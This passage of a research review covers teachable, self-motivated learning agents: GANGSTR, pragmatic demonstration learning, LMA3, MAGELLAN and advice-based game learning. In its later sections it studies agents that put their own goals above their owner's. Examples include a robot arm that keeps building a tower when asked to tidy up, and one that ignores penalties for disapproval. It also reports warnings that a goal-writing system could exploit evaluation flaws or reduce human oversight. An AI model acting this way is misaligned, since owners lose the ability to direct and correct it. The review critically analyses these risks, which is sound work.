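Three other experiments in the thesis varied the share of goals that came from outside the agent. The simulator supplied these goals, choosing valid ones at random. For picking up and placing a block, the success rate rose from 0.63 with no outside goals to 0.99 when half the goals came from outside, and stayed at 0.99 when all did. For rotating a block in a robot hand, average success was highest when all the goals came from outside, though the results varied a lot between runs. A third task, with an egg-shaped object, showed no clear pattern. The tests used the same kind of outside goals, which favours agents that trained on more of them. Even so, a moderate rate was not consistently better than a high one. The evidence that a little teaching can make a large difference is much stronger.

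### Whether the learner models its teacher

The thesis version of GANGSTR can ask for lessons, which might have justified the checklist's "yes" for modelling the tutor. Its chance of asking is

exp(−β × average recent change in success rate)

where a larger β makes the agent ask less readily. With β = 50, an average change of 0.02 gives a 37% chance of asking, and a change of 0.1 gives less than 1%. The agent therefore asks when it has stopped improving.

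The agent models its own progress, not its teacher. A later chapter of the thesis says that the system implements "reciprocal modelling", but the thesis's description of the method does not support this.

Choosing when to ask also made little difference. The agent that monitored its progress to decide when to ask reached a success rate of 0.93, while agents that asked about as often but at random reached 0.91 to 0.92. That gap is well within the variation between runs.

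### Inferring a goal from a demonstration

GANGSTR's teacher stated its goals outright. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, studied a learner that had to work them out. Two simulated robot arms, a teacher and a learner, faced three blocks and the same 35 goals as DECSTR. For a demonstration *d* made of states *s*₁ … *s*ₙ and actions *a*₁ … *a*ₙ, the learner computes

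P(*g* | *d*) ∝ P(*g*) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *g*) × … × π(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ, *g*)

The learner calculates the probability of the demonstration under each goal by multiplying the probabilities of the demonstrated movements. It takes these probabilities from its own policy π instead of the teacher's.

For example, a red and a green block might be together on a table, with a blue block some distance away. The teacher wants either blue close to red or all three blocks together, and the learner thinks these goals are equally likely. The teacher picks up the blue block and puts it by the red one. With invented numbers, the learner would make these two moves with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 if it had the first goal, and 0.9 and 0.4 if it had the second. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, so the learner gives "blue close to red" a probability of 0.30 ÷ 0.66, or about 45%. It therefore guesses "all three blocks together",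 which is wrong if the teacher's goal was "blue close to red".

Now the teacher picks up the red block instead and carries it away from green to blue. The learner would take these two steps with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5 for the first goal, and 0.1 and 0.5 for the second. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the probability of "blue close to red" rises to 80%. Real demonstrations last up to 100 small movements, so slight differences in probability compound. If each of 100 movements were 5% more probable under one goal, the odds in its favour would be about 130 to 1.

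The researchers trained a "pedagogical" teacher by giving it an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its own successful movements. In situations chosen to be ambiguous, it gave the same demonstration for two different goals 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a "naive" teacher trained without the reward. A "pragmatic" learner got the same kind of reward for its own movements, while a "literal" learner did not. The reward teaches the pragmatic learner to act differently for different goals, so its policy can also be used to infer those goals more accurately from another agent's movements. Despite its name, this learner doesn't reason about why the teacher chose a particular demonstration.

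In each lesson, the learner guessed the goal of the teacher's demonstration, and the teacher told it whether the guess was right. The learner kept the demonstration only if the guess was right. It then tried to reach the goal it had guessed. The combined score below is the learner's accuracy in inferring goals multiplied by its success rate in reaching them.

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goals reached, 100 per goal | Combined score, 100 per goal | Combined score, 1,000 per goal |
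|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, using both methods quadrupled the naive pair's score. With 1,000, the naive pair closed most of the gap. The pragmatic learner accounted for more of the gain when demonstrations were scarce. This is encouraging for teaching by people, because engineers can change how a robot learns more easily than how its owner demonstrates.

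Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent modelled the other. The teacher checked whether its movements would be clear to itself, on the assumption that they would then be clear to the learner.

### The limits of simulated teachers

That assumption was fairly safe because the two agents had the same kind of arm, perceived the blocks in the same way and shared a list of goals. With a human teacher, the correspondence problem would return, because the method needs the probability of each of the teacher's movements under the learner's own policy.

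GANGSTR's teacher had a similar advantage, since it sent goals as complete lists of yes-or-no values that the agent could interpret immediately. Akakzia notes that a person would find it hard to specify every relation between every pair of blocks, and suggests accepting partial goals or instructions such as "build a pyramid". The teacher also had access to every arrangement that GANGSTR had discovered, which a person watching the arm would have to remember or guess.

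The worlds were small enough for programmers to list what was worth learning. When GANGSTR's teacher gave lessons in 20% of episodes, it ran out of new arrangements to propose after about 30% of the training. An experiment like that can't show whether an agent would keep finding new things to learn, although all three agents are marked as passing on open-ended learning in the checklist. None of the teachers had to persuade an agent to give up a goal it preferred.

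Colas et al. (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, later gave some of the teacher's work to a language model, which is still a program. A human teacher would also struggle to provide as much teaching as these experiments used. In the thesis version of GANGSTR, when 7% of episodes were social, the teacher proposed towers of five about 1,500 times. The demonstration study used 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals, or 3,500 in total. With only ten per goal, none of the four pairings mastered all the goals.

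## The research agenda after large language models, 2023 to 2026

In their 2021 agenda, Sigaud and colleagues thought machine learning was close to having the abilities a teachable autotelic agent needs, and that such agents might appear soon. They divided the remaining work into steps that mostly required engineering and questions nobody yet knew how to answer. Large language models soon made some of each kind of work easier, and members of the group began building them into their agents.

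### The steps and the harder questions

The first step was to merge IMAGINE and DECSTR. The combined agent would learn to move objects and understand sentences at the same time, and would tell its tutor which goal it was pursuing. Sigaud and colleagues called this "just a matter of integrative effort". They also saw no fundamental obstacle to adding a basic model of the tutor's beliefs, feedback on the agent's choice of goal, or conversation without fixed sentence patterns.

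Two of the harder questions were how an agent could read a tutor's tone of voice and how it could watch a single demonstration and immediately apply the lesson elsewhere, as children do. A child who sees an adult fit a peg into one block may try the same thing on every other block with a hole.

Another open question was symbol grounding, or how words get their meaning for the agent. DECSTR can use "red above green" as a label for real arrangements of blocks, but its words don't form a system in which each one gets part of its meaning from the others. For example, it can't explain "below" by using "above", as a person can.

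The researchers hoped psychologists would benefit too. Experimenters can control a robot pupil's behaviour exactly, which they can't do with a child, so they could use robots to study how people tutor. Children might also learn by teaching a robot. But the robots of the time were too unlike children to be convincing pupils.

### When the agent and its teacher want different things

To choose between its own goals and its teacher's, an agent needs what Sigaud and colleagues call an arbitration mechanism, whose settings would give it the "personality" that makes it easy or hard to teach. They don't specify the mechanism, but a simple version could score each goal *g* as

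score(*g*) = expected learning progress on *g* + *w* × (1 if the teacher has asked for *g*, otherwise 0)

and pursue the goal with the highest score. The number *w* would then determine how teachable the agent is. With *w* = 0, the agent follows only its own progress, much like the ball-throwing arm of 2012. With a very large *w*, it adopts every goal that its teacher proposes, as GANGSTR did.

Values in between can produce odd behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot arm expects progress of 0.10 from building a tower. Its owner asks it to put the blocks back in their box, but it expects no progress from that because it can already do it perfectly. If *w* is 0.2, the arm tidies up, and if *w* is 0.05, it carries on with the tower. But once it has nearly mastered the tower and expects progress of only 0.02, it will tidy up even with *w* at 0.05. The owner would find that the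 arm's willingness to help varied from day to day for reasons unrelated to how much the request mattered.

A high *w* makes an agent more useful to its teacher but does not guarantee safety. The agent would also obey a careless or malicious teacher, and the bonus has no effect on goals that the teacher never mentions. Deducting points for disapproval would not be enough. If the arm's expected progress from knocking towers onto the floor is 0.30, a deduction of 0.2 leaves that goal with a score of 0.10, which may still be the highest. A prohibition or an order to stop has to be a limit that no amount of expected progress can outweigh. Designers could then let teachability vary between agents while giving all of them the same limits.

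Sigaud and colleagues called a wholly self-directed agent useless in the 2021 version of their paper, and "useless, perhaps even dangerous" in the published version. Their remedy is still teaching, but this relies on persuasion, which can fail.

### A language model as a stand-in for culture

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, judged autotelic agents seriously limited in the variety of their goals, their exploration and their ability to generalise. The following year, Colas et al. tried to widen the range of goals with an agent called LMA3. They reasoned that people get most of their goals from other people, so an agent learning alone is unlikely to discover goals that people care about. Their algorithms needed too much practice for a person to teach them live, so the team used ChatGPT as a "(crude) model of human interests,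 biases and common-sense".

LMA3 acts in a text simulation of a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It takes 25 actions per episode, and the language model does three jobs:

- After each episode, it reads a record of what happened and describes up to ten things that the agent achieved. These descriptions become possible goals.
- After the first 4,000 episodes, it also proposes a new goal before each attempt and breaks it into two to four steps that the agent has already achieved. To serve a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair, for example, the agent fries the potato, roasts the apple and then puts both on the chair.
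- It judges which goals the agent has reached, and so supplies the rewards.

LMA3's learning method is very simple. The kitchen is the same at the start of every episode, so LMA3 stores the shortest sequence of actions that has achieved each goal and replays it when needed.

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. That overstates how many skills it had, because "grab" and "pick up" can describe the same action. Colas et al. also wrote 69 goals that they did not show to the agent. On average over five runs, LMA3's memory contained action sequences that achieved 98% of them. The researchers needed a perfect checker to find some of these sequences, because the language model had described other events in the same episodes.

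People still had some influence over the goals. When the researchers replaced 11 simple examples in the describer's instructions with 11 more elaborate ones, they lastingly increased the variety of goals, whereas the language model's own proposals had increased it only slightly. Nearly all of those proposals were recipes, which the researchers attribute to the limited range of activities in the kitchen environment.

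The judge was a weaker point. On 100 episodes that people had checked, it missed 9% of real successes and counted 9% of failures as successes. These errors matter a lot for difficult goals. If an agent achieves a goal in one attempt out of 20 and the error rates stay the same, about two thirds of the successes the judge counts will be false. LMA3 also keeps the shortest sequence, so a short false success can replace a longer real one.

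LMA3 makes considerable progress on richer language and on inventing goals, but it avoids arbitration. The language model that acts as the teacher also supplies the agent's own goals, so the teacher never conflicts with those goals.

### Choosing among 25,000 goals

An agent with thousands of possible goals has to choose which ones to practise. The usual method measures progress through repeated attempts at each goal, which takes too long when there are so many. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), Gaven, Carta and colleagues trained a language-model agent to predict its progress instead. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer are among the co-authors.

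The agent has a second network, *C*, which reads a goal and estimates the agent's chance of achieving it. By keeping older copies of this network, MAGELLAN can compute

progress on *g* = | *C*now(*g*) − *C*earlier(*g*) |

If the current copy estimates a 60% chance of reaching a goal and the older copy estimated 40%, progress is 0.2. Each attempt also changes the estimates for similar goals, so the agent can learn something about its chances of growing a lion by trying to grow a different animal. It usually picks goals with probability proportional to their estimated progress, but it picks at least a fifth of them at random.

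Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text version of IMAGINE's world. They gave the agent 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible because a necessary object was missing. Only 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involved growing carnivores, the hardest task. Over 500,000 episodes and eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach at least 90% success in every category without expert help. A method that used expert-defined categories learned faster because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once.

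MAGELLAN also made fairly good predictions about goals it had never practised. Its average error in predicting the chance of success was 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the method with expert categories and 0.53 for one that tracked every goal separately. Its error was higher for goals involving carnivores, at 0.30.

This largely solves a problem that earlier autotelic agents had with large sets of goals, at least in a small text world. But the researchers supplied the goals, and nobody taught the agent. Its predictions could still help a tutor, because an agent that can estimate its own abilities can report which requests it can't yet carry out. Gaven and colleagues used a small language model with 248 million parameters, and they advise against generalising their results to open-ended learning in the real world.

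### Advice from people who had played the game

Human teachers finally appear in *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 122 people to play simple video games without being told the rules, and analysed the results of 120. Each person played five of ten games. One group of 40 learned from experience alone and then wrote advice for future players. A second group received that advice, and a third received advice written by the researchers' computer model. The model learned the same games under the same three conditions.

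The model represents a possible set of rules, or theory *T*, as a small program that it can run. It judges each theory by its experience *E* and by the advice *L*:

P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) × P(*L* | *T*) × P(*T*)

It estimates P(*L* | *T*) by using a language model to calculate how likely someone who believed *T* would be to write that exact message. For example, suppose yellow blocks are at first equally likely to be deadly or harmless, and someone who believes they are deadly is eight times as likely to write "avoid yellow" as someone who believes they are harmless. The message raises the probability of "deadly" to 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. If the player then touches a yellow block and survives, which would happen only one time in 20 with a deadly block, the odds fall from 8:1 to 0.4:1, and the probability to 29%.

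Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines speed and success, people gained 0.12 and the model 0.04. With advice written by the model, people gained 0.15 and the model 0.09. The difference between the two kinds of advice was significant for the model but not for people. Human advice included encouragement, general strategies and analogies ("orange is like terminator") that other people could use and the model couldn't.

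About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a person and a model were both told that harmless green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided the blocks completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. The formula can correct bad advice only if the player gathers evidence against it, and a player who believes the warning has little reason to do so.

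The experiment shows that a machine can learn from a single message written by an ordinary person, a large improvement on needing thousands of lessons from a program. But the writers never saw the learners, so they couldn't adjust their help, react to mistakes or try to change a learner's goal. The game's rules also defined winning, so advice could only change the player's beliefs about how to win. Evidence can settle a disagreement between advice and experience about a fact, but it can't settle a conflict between goals, such as when an owner wants the blocks put away and a robot's goal is to build a tower.

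### What fluent language changes

Sigaud and colleagues expected a combination of the agents they surveyed to lack only one ability, fluent conversation, which language models now have. Fluency doesn't produce that combination, but it helps with several of its parts.

With a large language model, an agent no longer needs fixed sentence patterns and can follow instructions that nobody anticipated. It can also ask what a tutor means by an ambiguous "no". It would still have to change the right part of itself in response, and to notice disapproval that the tutor expresses only by a look.

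The symbol grounding problem has almost reversed. In DECSTR, words referred to blocks but hardly related to one another, while a language model starts with rich relations between words and has to connect them to what it can do. In MAGELLAN, for example, the language model's internal representation did not separate possible goals from impossible ones until it was trained in Little-Zoo, and results were poor when the researchers kept the language model fixed. A much larger model might have encoded from the start that plants need water to grow, but it would be less likely to encode whether a particular gripper can hold a particular block.

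Practice can provide that kind of knowledge, and curiosity seems to make practice more productive. In *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, robots with a reward for curiosity learned language tasks such as "push left magenta dumbbell" significantly faster than robots without one. The benefit was especially clear for complex tasks like pushing objects.

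Fluency in language doesn't determine how an agent chooses between its own goals and those people give it. An agent may understand that its owner wants the blocks put away and still prefer to build a tower. Fluency also doesn't give an agent a reason to set goals. A language model can list goals when asked, but *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that goal-setting in current systems still largely lacks the internal drives that open-ended exploration needs. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) tests whether a language-model agent placed in an unfamiliar simulated world will play or invent tasks without being prompted to.

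### Whether a language model can replace a human teacher

The LMA3 experiments used about 550,000 requests to ChatGPT, at a cost of roughly $4,400, to describe and judge more episodes than any person could have. The video-game study suggests that using a language model as the tutor need not make the teaching worse, since people learned at least as well from its advice as from other people's. Oudeyer describes language models as "culture models", and much of what a tutor tells a child about kitchens or blocks is common knowledge that such a model can pass on.

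Colas, however, is convinced that agents will need to interact with their peers and with humans, and take part in a shared culture. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik gives one reason to doubt that a language model is enough. In an account from the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik describes AI as a new way to access and recombine existing cultural knowledge, whereas children also discover new things. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* provides some evidence of a similar gap. The company let AI agents evolve pictures without telling them what to create. The agents often noticed interesting patterns but were more likely than people to get stuck on them, and people were better at developing a lucky accident into something new.

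These objections concern creativity, and better models may overcome them. A harder problem is that a language model's training data, drawn from many people's writing, doesn't show what a particular owner wants at a given time. The model can take over the thousands of routine lessons, but the owner still has to say which goals matter. That need not take long, judging by how few lessons GANGSTR needed.

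### Whether agents should set their own goals

Colas still thinks AI systems should set their own goals. In the abstract of *Autotelic Curiosity*, a 2026 Aalto University talk, Colas calls the drive to set and pursue one's own goals a "key missing ingredient" in AI. Colas argues that people's goals and behaviour change together, and that a skill learned for one purpose often turns out to be useful for another. A system whose goals never change has fewer chances to discover such uses. Science may be the best case for this view, because scientists have to decide which questions to ask. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) cites autotelic methods that have already helped researchers explore the behaviour of artificial protocells and gene networks.

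Oudeyer's recent work applies the idea to language models themselves. In a method called ACES, the models invent varied and difficult programming puzzles, which can test them and help them improve. Inria's 2026 call for a doctoral student to work under Oudeyer, *Autotelic Exploration for Automatic Evaluation of Large Generative AI Models*, extends this to AI safety. The planned system would choose a kind of weakness to look for, write new tests based on earlier ones and keep the informative results. It is meant to find vulnerabilities and dangerous behaviour in the tested models before they are released. The call does not discuss the risks of giving agents their own goals.

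*Habitats* (2026) describes a system that automatically writes goals for simulated agents as executable programs. Its code is on Google DeepMind's public repository. The developers warn that outside a simulation the system could produce unintended goals, exploit flaws in evaluation or reduce human oversight. For any real-world use they want restricted permissions, human approval before deployment, and reliable ways to halt the system and undo what it has done, none of which a bonus for obedience can provide.

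One reply is that no agent's goals are entirely its own. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that an open-ended agent's goals are always constrained by its design or its standing instructions. But those instructions can be very loose. The paper's example, to maximise one's long-term creative impact, would permit many things that the person who wrote it might not want.

The case for self-chosen goals is strongest when the agent is only practising. LMA3 could waste simulated food without consequence, and a useless puzzle from ACES wastes only computing time. Designers can let a system choose what to practise in a simulation and still require it to follow its user's goals afterwards. This is harder with the robots that Sigaud and colleagues had in mind, because they would continue to learn in people's homes and might choose to practise stacking with someone's plates.
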